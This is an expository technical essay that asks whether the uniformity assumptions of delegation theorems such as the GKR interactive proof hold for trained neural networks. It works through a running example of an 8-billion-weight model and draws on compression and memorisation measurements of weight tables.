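# Do the uniformity assumptions of delegation theorems fit trained neural networks?

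## What delegation theorems promise and what they assume

Delegation of computation is the part of theoretical computer science that studies how someone with little computing power can hand a long calculation to a stronger party they don't trust and still rely on the answer. The stronger party, the prover, runs the calculation, announces a result and answers questions about it. The weaker party, the verifier, asks those questions, many of them random, and then accepts or rejects the result. This is useful only when questioning the prover takes far less computation than running the calculation. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives the example of volunteers who lend their home computers to search radio-telescope data and might report that a chunk of data holds nothing of interest when it does. A customer who buys answers from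 a large neural network is in much the same position as the verifier, because the provider may have run a smaller, cheaper network and the customer has no machine on which to repeat the run.

A protocol of this kind needs completeness, which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It also needs soundness, which means that no prover strategy can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability, called the soundness error. This error cannot be zero in any interesting case. Thaler (2023) points out in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that interaction is useless if the verifier must never err, because the prover could then predict every question in advance. Repeating the protocol can make the error arbitrarily small; for example, forty runs reduce an error of 1/2 to below one in a trillion.

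An interactive proof is sound even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, while an interactive argument is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. An argument's soundness also typically rests on a cryptographic assumption, for example that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash value. If somebody breaks the hash function, soundness is no longer guaranteed. In exchange, arguments apply more widely. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one, due to Kilian, that covers every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

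In early interactive proofs for general computations, the honest prover's running time grew exponentially with the memory the computation used, which made the proofs impractical (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*). In a doubly efficient interactive proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in time nearly linear in the length of the input, while soundness still holds against every cheating prover. Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, observes that such proofs exist only for problems that a polynomial-time verifier could solve alone. The verifier therefore gains only speed, so a theorem is useful only if it leaves the verifier with less work than the original computation.

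### Circuits and their descriptions

Many delegation theorems treat a computation as a circuit, a loop-free diagram of gates in which each gate combines the values of earlier ones. Boolean circuits have gates that compute AND, OR and NOT on bits, and arithmetic circuits have gates that add or multiply numbers. The size S of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth D is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly the time the computation would take with unlimited parallel processors.

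A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a general problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. The family is uniform if a single short program can write out every member. The usual condition, log-space uniformity, also limits the program's working memory to an amount proportional to log S. Vasudevan (2021), in *Computational Efficiency and Delegation*, states this more conveniently in terms of a program that takes the label of any gate and returns the gate's type and the labels of its inputs.

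Adding n numbers in a binary tree is a uniform computation. Gate j on any level adds the values of gates 2j and 2j + 1 on the level below, and that one rule describes the whole tree. For 1,048,576 numbers, the tree has 1,048,575 gates and depth 20, and the program that describes it needs little more memory than a couple of 20-bit counters.

Now suppose the circuit multiplies each input by its own constant before adding, and coin tosses determine the constants for each n. The tree is as regular as before, but the family is non-uniform because no rule produces the constants, and writing out the circuit requires a list of them. This example resembles a neural network, whose basic operation is a weighted sum with stored coefficients.

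Every circuit, uniform or not, has an explicit description. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) represents it as a binary string that lists the gates in a fixed order, each with its label and incoming edges. The string has at least S entries, so just reading it takes a verifier about as many steps as the computation took. A succinct description falls between this listing and a pure program. It is a string of polylogarithmic length (at most some fixed power of a logarithm) from which a simple machine can rebuild the whole circuit, so it can hold only a little arbitrary data.

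### The theorem of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum

The central result about doubly efficient proofs concerns log-space uniform circuits. Take a circuit C from such a family, with n inputs, size S and depth D, and a claim that C(x) = y. Goldwasser and colleagues gave an interactive proof of this claim, the GKR protocol, with these costs:

- verifier's time: about n + D · polylog(S)
- honest prover's time: poly(S)
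- communication: D · polylog(S) bits

Here polylog(S) is some fixed power of log S, and poly(S) is some fixed power of S. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) states the theorem in this form, with a soundness error of 2<sup>−σ</sup> if the parties repeat the protocol σ times, using σ times the resources.

The original paper has a weaker bound for the verifier, n · poly(D, log S), in which the input length multiplies the other terms instead of adding to them. The difference is harmless for a short input and a shallow circuit, but for a long input it can determine whether delegation saves anything, so it matters which bound a citation of "the GKR theorem" refers to. The additive bound is the right one to use, because the term n comes from a single step at the end, where the verifier evaluates an encoding of the input at one point.

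The verifier's running time depends on the circuit's size only through its logarithm. This is the theorem's attraction, and also the reason for its main condition, uniformity. A verifier this fast cannot take the circuit as an additional input because, as Goldwasser and colleagues put it, "it has no time to read it!" Uniformity gives the verifier a short implicit representation of the circuit to work from instead. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that non-uniform circuits offer no such shortcut, so the verifier has to go through the whole circuit, which takes as much work as running it. They give a separate theorem for this case that divides the work differently.

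Low depth is a further condition. If each of a computation's S steps must wait for the one before it, D is close to S and the bound is useless. Other theorems replace this condition with a different one. Goldreich surveys a result of Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum for computations of any depth that run in polynomial time and use little memory, and Berger and colleagues have extended that line of work to longer running times. Uniform circuits are not a stated condition of either result, but both assume uniformity because they start from an algorithm, which is one fixed program for all input lengths.

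The classic theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, while neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which round at nearly every step. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, relax this assumption with a protocol in which both parties compute approximately over the complex numbers. The verifier accepts an output close enough to the exact value and, with high probability, rejects one too far from it. The protocol requires public bounds on the size of the gate values, and its fast verifier still requires a log-space uniform circuit, so the result does not remove the uniformity assumption.

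### Polynomials that magnify a single error

It is not obvious that a verifier could catch a cheating prover in a circuit it has no time to evaluate, and Vasudevan describes a naive method that fails. The verifier starts at the output gate, asks for the values of its two inputs, checks that they add or multiply to the claimed output, then picks one input at random and repeats the process down the circuit. A cheating prover needs only one false value at each level, and the verifier detects the lie only if it follows the false values all the way down. In a circuit of depth D, the prover can escape with probability as high as 1 − 2<sup>−D</sup>, so at depth 20 the verifier may catch only about one attempt in a million.

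The solution is to encode the values so that one wrong entry changes almost the whole encoding. This requires a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division work. The simplest kind is the set of remainders modulo a prime p. In the field with five elements, written F<sub>5</sub>, 3 + 4 = 2 and 3 · 2 = 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 2.

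Thaler's textbook has a table of four numbers, 1, 2, 1, 4, that shows how the encoding works. Label the entries by two bits, so that f(0,0) = 1, f(0,1) = 2, f(1,0) = 1 and f(1,1) = 4. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most one in each variable and agrees with the table at these four points. It is the table's multilinear extension:

f̃(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 2(1 − x₁)x₂ + x₁(1 − x₂) + 4x₁x₂

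At each pair of bits, one product equals 1 and the other three equal 0, so the formula gives the right entry. The formula multiplies out to 1 + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. We can also evaluate it at other field elements. At (3, 4), for example, the value is 1 + 4 + 24 = 29, which is 4 in F<sub>5</sub>. This extends the original four values to 25, one for each pair of elements of F<sub>5</sub>.

Suppose a cheat changes the last entry from 4 to 3. The tables then differ in only one of four entries, but their extensions differ by x₁x₂, which is zero only at the 9 of 25 points where x₁ or x₂ is zero. A verifier that compares the extensions at a random point therefore catches the change with probability 16/25.

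Over a large enough field, two different low-degree polynomials almost always take different values at a random point. In one variable, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d and so has at most d roots. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to many variables. Two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. A table of 2<sup>33</sup> entries, about 8.6 billion, has a multilinear extension in 33 variables with total degree at most 33. Over a field whose size is a prime near 2<sup>61</sup>, the extensions of two such tables that differ in a single entry agree at a random point with probability at most about 1.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup>.

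Thaler shows that someone who holds a table of N entries can evaluate its extension at any point in a number of steps proportional to N. If the entries are arbitrary, they must read all of them, because each one affects the value at almost every point. Fewer steps can be enough only if the table has some regularity, as the wiring of the adding tree above does.

### Architecture and weights

A neural network alternates weighted sums with simple fixed functions. A language model is a neural network that takes a text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and returns a score for every token that might come next. The function it computes depends on its architecture and its weights. The architecture is the fixed plan of its operations, including the number, size and order of its layers. The weights are the coefficients in the sums, which training adjusts repeatedly to fit data. Listed in order,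 the weights form a table W with N entries.

A network's architecture takes far less space to describe than its weights. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B, a language model with public weights, as a stack of 36 layers with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads (parts of attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on other tokens). A few more figures and a page or so of code complete the description of the architecture. The model also has 8.2 billion weights, for which nobody knows a short description. In the terms used above, the architecture resembles the adding tree and the weights resemble the list of constants.

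A verifier without time to read all of W might still look up single entries. This is called query access or random access. "Random" means only that the verifier can go to any position, in any order, in one step; the table's contents are fixed. Goldreich assumes the same for ordinary inputs, where both parties can read any input bit in one step. Theorists often call such a table an oracle, a black box that takes an index and returns the entry stored there.

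A random oracle is a black box that answers each new query with a uniformly random string and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) proposed it as a tool for designing protocols. The designer gives all parties, including the attacker, access to the same public random function, proves the protocol secure in that setting, and then replaces the function with a concrete hash function. A random oracle has no stored data behind it, whereas a weight table holds N particular numbers that came out of training and may have structure.

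A random oracle can be mistaken for an oracle that gives access to a network's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a construction by Micali that handles very general computations with a nearly linear-time verifier "in the random oracle model", meaning that the parties share an idealised hash function. The verifier cannot use that function to look up weights, so someone applying the result to a network still has to say how the verifier learns anything about W. The reverse mistake is to apply a limit proved with a random oracle to one particular table of trained weights without a further argument.

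### A running example

The running example is a round-number version of such a model. It has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits (16 gigabytes) in total. A provider runs it once on a text of 2,048 tokens and claims that it produced a certain output.

Each weight in such a run takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, the count used in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), so the total is 2 × 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2,048, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. As *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes, this leaves out the products that attention forms between tokens, which involve no weights. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) puts these extra operations at 2 × layers × context length × attention width per token. With 36 layers, a context of 2,048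 tokens and an assumed width of 4,096, that comes to 6 × 10<sup>8</sup>, less than 4 per cent of the 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> for the weights.

These figures show why the GKR bound is attractive. If the circuit has about one gate per operation, log S is about 45. If the 36 layers unfold into 5,000 levels of gates, and polylog(S) is the square of the logarithm with no large constant in front, the verifier needs about ten million steps, a three-millionth of the work of running the network. The 5,000 levels are a guess, and the assumption about polylog(S) is optimistic.

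But in ten million steps the verifier could read fewer than one in every 800 weights, and the output depends on all of them. The verifier can skip gates in the adding tree because a short rule fully describes them. The network's architecture provides such a rule for the order of operations, but not for the 16 gigabytes of weights that distinguish this network from others with the same architecture. The theorem requires a short description of the circuit, and most of this network's description is learned data, so it is unclear what happens to the theorem's guarantee.

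## Deciding whether the uniformity condition applies to the claim

The uniformity condition applies to the computation that the proof is about. A neural network can take part in a claim without being that computation, so the first step is to write the claim out in full. Here are three claims that a provider might make:

- The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, which a network worked out, is 18.
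- The network with weight table W, run on this text of 2,048 tokens, gave this output.
- A certain judge model rates at least 95 per cent of the network's replies to customers as harmless.

In the claim about the divisor, the network is the prover. The theorem's circuit describes the arithmetic, so the weights do not matter. In the claim about W, the network is the computation that the verifier checks, so the circuit includes the weights and the uniformity condition becomes a problem. In the claim about harmlessness, both networks are oracles. The verifier calls them and uses their replies without proof of how they were produced. A phrase such as "verified model output" could refer to any of these claims, and a theorem that covers one may not cover the others.

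### The network as prover

An interactive proof is sound against every prover strategy, including a neural network's. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to define a Self-Proving model, which answers a question x with y and then answers a verifier's queries about y. The paper starts from a ground truth F\*, a function that gives the right answer to every question, and a hand-written verifier for F\* with soundness error s. Lecture slides from MIT write the claim as f<sub>θ</sub>(x) = f\*(x), where θ is the weights. The verifier checks y against f\* and needs no information about θ.

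The test task was computing the greatest common divisor. The proof is a pair of integers called Bézout coefficients. For 252 and 198, these are 4 and −5, because 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18. The verifier can check this equation and check that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide 18 by this equation, so none can be larger than 18. The prover sends a single message, and the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

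Amit and colleagues trained a language model with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. After ordinary training, it gave the right divisor for 99.8 per cent of test pairs, but no proofs. After training on accepted proofs, it proved its answer for 60.3 per cent of pairs, and this rose to 96 per cent when the training examples also showed intermediate steps of the calculation. The weights therefore affect how often the model produces a proof that the verifier accepts, but they don't affect soundness. A model that produces an accepted proof on a fraction β of questions is thus right on at least a fraction β − s of them.

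Harder tasks need other proof systems, and the paper points to the GKR protocol, among others. The circuit in the GKR theorem computes F\*, so it is F\* that must have log-space uniform circuits of low depth. This is a reasonable requirement for a task with a short, exact definition. But many tasks people give language models have no such definition. For example, nobody can write a circuit that decides whether a summary of a contract is fair.

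*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) handles tasks of this kind by training the verifier too. One example is checking whether a program meets a specification written partly in everyday language. The verifier learns from labelled examples to minimise either its average error or its worst error. The guarantee of a hand-written verifier does not carry over to a trained one, so its soundness has to be measured.

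A proof in this role also does not show which network produced the answer. Passing depends only on whether the divisor is right, so a provider can pass after secretly substituting a smaller network, or fail after faithfully running the larger one if it returns a wrong answer such as 9. A customer who wants to know that a particular network ran needs a proof of a different claim.

### The network as an oracle

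Chen and colleagues model some tasks as a circuit with oracle gates, which send a question to a black box and pass on the reply. In their example, a language model writes a long legal contract and the oracle is a human expert who judges its passages. The verifier has a succinct description of the circuit around the oracle gates and can also call the oracle, so only the surrounding circuit needs a short description. "Ask about each passage and count the approvals" is a short program, and it is just as short if a judge model with 8 billion weights replaces the expert. For the verifier to need only a few oracle calls, their protocols require further conditions on the computation or the oracle.

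For claims about averages, a few calls are enough. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study how an auditor can check statistics such as accuracy or harmlessness with the help of the model's owner. The parties can call the model and an evaluator that scores each reply 0 or 1. Let g be the gap between the error that the auditor tolerates in the claimed average and the error that it must catch. A simple version of the protocol has three steps:

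1. The auditor sends a short description of about 1/g² randomly chosen inputs.
2. The owner runs the model and the evaluator on all of them and returns the scores.
3. The auditor checks that the average of the scores is close to the claim, then recomputes about 1/g of them.

With g = 0.01, the owner does about 10,000 evaluations and the auditor about 100, ignoring constant factors. Recomputing a small share is enough because an owner who wants to shift the average must falsify many scores. If 1 per cent of the returned scores are false, 300 random checks miss all of them with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. The protocol does not use a circuit for either network, so neither network's weights need a short description.

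The two parties may also use different judges. Suppose these can disagree completely on a fraction ρ of inputs and differ by at most γ on the rest. Their average disagreement is then at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. Couteau and colleagues have protocols that work whenever the gap g is greater than 2κ. If the judges disagree on 1 per cent of inputs and agree on all others, the protocols work when the gap is more than 2 percentage points.

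When the network is treated as an oracle, the theorem counts each call to it as one step, so the verifier saves only by making fewer calls. In the running example, one call takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, so 300 calls take about 10<sup>16</sup>. The verifier must also know that the replies come from the right network, and Couteau and colleagues assume that the model does not change during the audit. If the customer can reach the network only through the provider's server, relying on a reply means accepting the further claim that this network gave this output on this input. The uniformity condition applies to that claim because it is about the network as a computation. Treating the network as an oracle therefore avoids the condition only for a verifier that can run the network itself or has another trusted way to call it.

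### The network as the computation: a fixed network and a growing text

In the claim "W on input x gives y", the circuit carries out the network's operations. Uniformity is a property of a family of circuits, so we must decide which family this circuit belongs to. One choice is to keep the network fixed and let the input text grow.

Most researchers who study what transformers can compute make this choice. They compare the transformer, the architecture of the language model in the running example, with a class of circuits called TC<sup>0</sup>. These circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, and their threshold gates can take any number of bits and test whether at least k of them are 1. Early results placed transformers in non-uniform TC<sup>0</sup>. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, considered this unsatisfactory because non-uniform classes contain problems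 that no algorithm can solve. They proved that a log-space uniform family of threshold circuits can simulate any transformer with d layers in which every value has at most c log n bits, where n is the number of tokens. The circuits have depth 3 + (9 + 2d<sub>⊕</sub>)d, where d<sub>⊕</sub> is the constant depth of a circuit that approximately adds n numbers, so the depth does not grow with the length of the text.

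In the proof, the weights are part of the program of the log-space machine that constructs the circuit. Each layer applies a few fixed functions, for example one that scores how relevant one token is to another. If the input to such a function has c log n bits, it has only n<sup>c</sup> possible values, so a circuit of depth 3 can work as a lookup table for all of them. The machine writes out this table by counting through the inputs and computing the function on each, which requires the weights. The log-space condition limits the machine's working memory but not the length of its program, as long as the program stays the same for every n.

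Later papers proved stricter uniformity and changed the precision assumptions. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved log-time uniformity, meaning a program can answer any question about a gate in time proportional to log n. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) allowed much higher precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found exactly which circuit classes transformers match when they append filler symbols to the text. In the table, softmax attention is the standard kind, in which a token draws on others in proportion to their scores. In average-hard attention, a token draws equally on only the tokens with the highest score.

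| Result | Precision on n tokens | Circuit class |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* | at most about log n bits per value; log n memory for each layer's functions | within log-space uniform TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* | at most about log n bits; the same weights for every n | within log-time uniform TC<sup>0</sup> |
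| Chiang, softmax attention | polynomially many bits | within log-time uniform TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Chiang, average-hard attention | exact, with rational weights and no layer normalisation | within log-time uniform TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Svete and colleagues, with filler symbols | from about log n to polynomially many bits | exactly log-space uniform TC<sup>0</sup>, if a log-space machine can write the weights |

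These circuits also meet the depth condition of the GKR theorem. The theorem requires gates with two inputs, and replacing each threshold gate with a small circuit of these gates multiplies the depth by a factor proportional to log n. Goldreich's statement of the theorem allows any depth that grows more slowly than every fixed power of n. The theorem therefore formally covers the claim that W on input x gives y when the network is fixed and the text grows.

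The results in the table describe a single pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their setting excludes a transformer that takes its own earlier output as input, which is how a language model writes a long reply. This exclusion matters less for checking a reply than for generating one, because the claim already includes the whole reply. A circuit can take both the prompt and the reply and confirm in one pass that each token is the one the network scores highest after the tokens before it. This works if the provider always chooses the highest-scoring token, or fixes its random choices in advance and adds them to the claim.

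### The constant in the fixed-network reading

Under the fixed-network reading, a network would satisfy the theorem whatever its weights. If coin tosses had set all 8 billion weights in the running example, the same proof would place the network in log-space uniform TC<sup>0</sup>, because the program that writes the circuits can contain any finite table. Every fixed transformer passes this test, so the verifier can't use the result to determine how much computation it takes to check a particular one.

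The constants that asymptotic notation leaves out are large here. The GKR bound, n + D · polylog(S), treats the size of the program that describes the circuits as a constant, but this program contains 16 gigabytes of weights. Reading them once takes 8 billion steps, far more than the ten million that the bound gave earlier. For n to equal the number of weights, the text would need 8 billion tokens, about four million times as many as in the example.

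The lookup tables involve an even larger constant. Suppose the network represents each token as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, or 65,536 bits. A table for a function of one such token has 2<sup>65,536</sup> rows, far too many for any prover. The table's size is still polynomial in n, because 2<sup>65,536</sup> is about 2,048 to the power 5,958, and the exponent does not change as the text grows. A practical protocol would use the direct circuit, with about one gate per operation. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* was written to find problems that transformers cannot solve, and its circuits work for that purpose but are not usable for delegation.

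### A growing network

The other choice is to let the network grow with its input, which gives a family of networks, one for each input length. Svete and colleagues classify these families by where their weights come from. In a fully uniform family, every input length uses the same weights. In an L-uniform family, a log-space machine writes out the weights for each length. Without either restriction, networks of different sizes need not have anything in common, and the family has the same excessive power as non-uniform circuits. For example, no algorithm can decide for every N whether the N-th program in a list ever halts, but such a family can, because the network for length N can store the answer.

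*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* also allows the weights to grow with n, but only if they are log-uniform, meaning that they follow a rule simple enough to keep the circuits log-time uniform. Trained weights have no known rule of this kind. A developer who builds a larger network trains again and gets new weights, which nobody can compute from the old ones. Unless trained weights turn out to have a short description, a family of trained networks is non-uniform, and the GKR theorem does not cover it.

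This distinction matters because the verifier has to check a particular table that came out of training. Svete and colleagues find that fully uniform and L-uniform families can solve exactly the same problems when precision grows with the text and the network repeats its layers a suitable number of times. But their result concerns which problems can be solved with some suitable choice of weights, and the existence of simpler weights for other networks does not help the verifier check this table.

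For delegation, it is better to model the network as growing, because the analysis then accounts for the work that comes from the network's size. The verifier delegates to avoid that work, and in the running example there are about four million times as many weights as tokens. If the text grows while the network stays fixed, the number of weights eventually becomes negligible compared with the number of tokens, which is the opposite of the verifier's situation.

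### The objection that real networks are finite

A customer has one network of one size and a text of limited length, so both limits may seem irrelevant. Any single circuit belongs to a non-uniform family and also to a uniform one, because a program can contain a copy of the circuit, so it is not meaningful to ask whether this one circuit is uniform. Merrill and Sabharwal similarly warn that their own results apply only when n is large enough and do not rule out a real transformer solving a hard problem on short texts.

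An asymptotic assumption can still lead to a definite number. In their paper on logic, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer needs more than about log log n bits of precision to spread its attention evenly over n tokens. By their calculation, the 16-bit format bfloat16 is enough for about 10<sup>42</sup> tokens, ordinary 16-bit floating point for about 10<sup>8</sup>, and an 8-bit format for only about 2,048. The precision assumption is therefore harmless for the 16-bit network in the running example, but an 8-bit version would already be at the limit.

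The same can be done for uniformity. A protocol for a single circuit still takes a definite number of steps, which under the earlier assumptions is roughly

n + D · (log₂ S)² + K

where K is the work the verifier must do to learn what it needs about the circuit. For the adding tree, K is a few steps per level. For the network, K is 8 billion if the verifier reads every weight. Uniformity guarantees a small K for a whole family. For a single network, the useful question is how large K is.

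A short argument that uses no limits shows why K is hard to reduce. Suppose the verifier knows only a string h(W) about W, and receives it before seeing the input. Suppose also that another table W′ has the same string but gives a different output y′ on some input x. By completeness, an honest prover can convince the verifier that W′ gives y′ on x. A cheating prover can then send the same messages to support the false claim that W gives y′ on x. The verifier sees the same string and messages in both cases, so it accepts the false claim as often as the true one.

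The string in any interactive proof of this form must therefore determine the network's output on every input, so a short string would be a short description of everything the network computes. Such descriptions must be rare among networks that compute different functions, because strings of a million bits can describe at most 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> of them, while there are 2<sup>128,000,000,000</sup> possible weight tables. However, many tables compute the same function, and training does not choose tables at random, so this count does not prove that a particular trained network lacks a short description.

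The argument assumes that the verifier never looks at W again, so it does not apply to a verifier that can query the weights. It also assumes that the cheating prover can find a suitable W′. An interactive argument can drop this second assumption by using a string for which a second matching table is too hard to find.

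## Testing whether the weights have a short description

The GKR theorem would apply to the trained network if a short string could replace the 16 gigabytes of weights in the running example. Chen and colleagues define what such a string must do.

### The formal definition

The definition applies to sets of numbers, and we can turn a weight table into a set. Number the bits of W from 1 to k, where k is 128 billion, and take the set of positions that hold a 1. This set has a succinct description if there is:

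- a string of length polylog(k), and
- a log-space machine that receives only the number k and writes out a circuit of depth polylog(k), which turns the string into a full list of the set's elements.

The circuit's size may be at most polynomial in the number of elements and log k.

The machine has a fixed program for all k, so W cannot be stored in it. The circuit must be shallow because depth multiplies the verifier's time in the GKR bound. If both conditions hold, we can join the circuit that rebuilds W to the circuit that runs the network. The combined circuit is log-space uniform, and its input is the short string followed by the text, so the theorem applies unchanged.

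The complexity theory blog post *And to make a long story short* (2011) gives a definition of succinctness that suits a verifier who looks up single entries. A string of length 2<sup>n</sup> is succinct if a circuit of size at most p(n), for some fixed polynomial p, can take any position i and return the i-th bit. For W, this circuit would take a 37-bit position as input.

Neither definition specifies which power of the logarithm counts as short. The logarithm of 128 billion is about 37, its cube is about 51,000, and its fourth power is about 1.9 million. Its seventh power is 95 billion, which is most of the table. As with uniformity, a single table cannot strictly satisfy or violate the definition, but 1.9 million bits, or about 230 kilobytes, is a generous limit for a network of this size.

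### Most tables have no short description

A fixed machine expands each string into at most one table, so strings of ℓ bits can describe at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> tables. For example, there are 1,024 tables of ten bits but only 63 strings of five bits or fewer, so at most about 6 per cent of those tables have a description that short.

The proportion falls quickly as the required saving grows. Fewer than one table in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself, however long the table is. For W, the limit of 1.9 million bits requires a saving of more than 126 billion bits. Allowing a choice among all machines with programs of up to a megabyte makes little difference, because it adds only about 8 million bits to the count.

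The verifier could also accept a description of another table that computes the same function. For example, we can reorder the hidden units in a layer without changing the output if we move their weights with them. If each of the 36 layers has 12,288 hidden units, the choice of order accounts for about 5.4 million bits, less than 0.01% of the table's size.

However, the weight tables of trained networks are not typical, and even an untrained network's table can have a short description. Developers usually fill the initial table with pseudorandom numbers, which a generator computes from a short seed. The seed and a few lines of code describe the whole table, even though statistical tests find no pattern in the numbers.

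Finding a short description can also be much harder than using one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses this problem. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn more from the scrambled code than from its inputs and outputs. If weights can hide an algorithm in this way, a short description could exist even though nobody can find it by examining the weights.

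A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and no algorithm can compute this length for every string. Compressing a string proves that it has a short description, but it may have one even if attempts to compress it fail.

### Compressing released weights

Many published language models store their weights in the 16-bit format bfloat16. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the weight's order of magnitude, as a power of two) and seven give the mantissa (its leading digits). *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this space six models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights use. It computed the entropy of each weight matrix, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the matrix's weights with a given value. The entropy was about 11 to 12 bits per weight.

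Almost all of the saving comes from compressing the exponents. *ZipServ* (2026) found that seven of the 256 possible exponents cover more than 95 per cent of the weights in models such as Llama-3-8B. The exponents have an entropy of only 2.57 to 2.74 bits, so each weight needs about 10.6 bits in total. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) uses this low entropy to shrink models to about 70 per cent of their size without changing any weight. At 10.6 bits per weight, the running example still needs 85 billion bits.

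The saving from compression reveals little about what the network learned. *LCT* (2026) reports that random numbers from a standard normal distribution, rounded to bfloat16, have an entropy of 10.46 bits, with 2.55 bits in the exponent. In Nemotron-H-8B, a trained language model, the exponents in the largest groups of weights have an entropy of 2.58 to 2.70 bits. Compression therefore mostly removes waste in the number format, and it would shrink random numbers by about as much.

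Tan and colleagues treat the entropy as a lower limit for any lossless code, which is correct only if the weights are independent draws from the measured distribution. A pattern in their order could allow a shorter code. *NeuralZip* (2026) looked for local patterns by grouping neighbouring exponents in fours, which reduced the entropy by 0.016 to 0.429 bits per exponent. In the running example, the largest of these reductions would save only another 3.4 billion bits. Grouping exponents in fours would not detect a long-range rule, such as a generator that produces all the weights from a seed.

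A developer can save more by rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantisation). Rounding changes the table and may change the output, so a proof about the rounded network does not support a claim about the original. But if the provider runs the rounded network, the claim is about the rounded weights. For AWQ, a widely used 4-bit format, Tan and colleagues found that the stored size is about 1.1 to 1.3 times the entropy. The entropy is therefore about 3.1 to 3.6 bits per weight, or 25 to 29 billion bits in the running example.

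Some plainer 4-bit formats have an entropy of only 0.4 to 0.7 bits per weight, because most weights round to the same few values. An entropy this low is useful only if the rounded network still works, and Tan and colleagues warn that lossy compression can reduce accuracy unpredictably. The exact point at which accuracy fails hardly matters here, because even at 0.4 bits per weight the table would take 3.2 billion bits, about 1,700 times the limit of 1.9 million.

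### Measuring what weights can memorise

Compression experiments can only give upper limits on the length of the shortest description of W, but memorisation experiments can give lower limits. Suppose a network has memorised some random data, and having W lets us encode that data in B fewer bits. If W had a description shorter than B bits, that description followed by the encoded data would be shorter than the original data. By the counting argument, random data almost never have such an encoding, so the description of W needs at least about B bits.

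Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured B for small transformers in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained the networks on tokens chosen uniformly at random, so there was no pattern to learn and they knew the exact amount of information in the data. They then increased the amount of data until the number of memorised bits stopped rising. The networks, which had between 80,000 and 6.9 million weights, stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight in bfloat16. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised this only to 3.83.

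The largest network stored 25 million bits. Its table has about 110 million bits, and the fourth power of the logarithm of that number is about 500,000. If the training data were truly random, any description of these weights would be about 50 times too long to count as succinct under the definition used here.

Other experiments found lower capacities. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another family of transformers and got about 0.78 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight, from tests with invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found about 2 bits per weight in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished network, but this result is a lower bound because the training was short.

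The table applies these figures to a network with 8 billion weights. The memorisation figures assume that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size.

| Measurement | Bits per weight | Total for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, as stored | 16 | 128 billion bits |
| Lossless compression, *ZipServ* | 10.6 | 85 billion bits |
| Random bell-curve numbers, *LCT* | 10.46 | 84 billion bits |
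| AWQ after ideal lossless compression, Tan and colleagues | 3.1–3.6 | 25–29 billion bits |
| Memorised random data, Morris and colleagues | 3.51 | 28 billion bits |
| Memorised facts, Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 16 billion bits |
| Memorised random data, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 6.3 billion bits |
| Fourth power of the logarithm | | 1.9 million bits |

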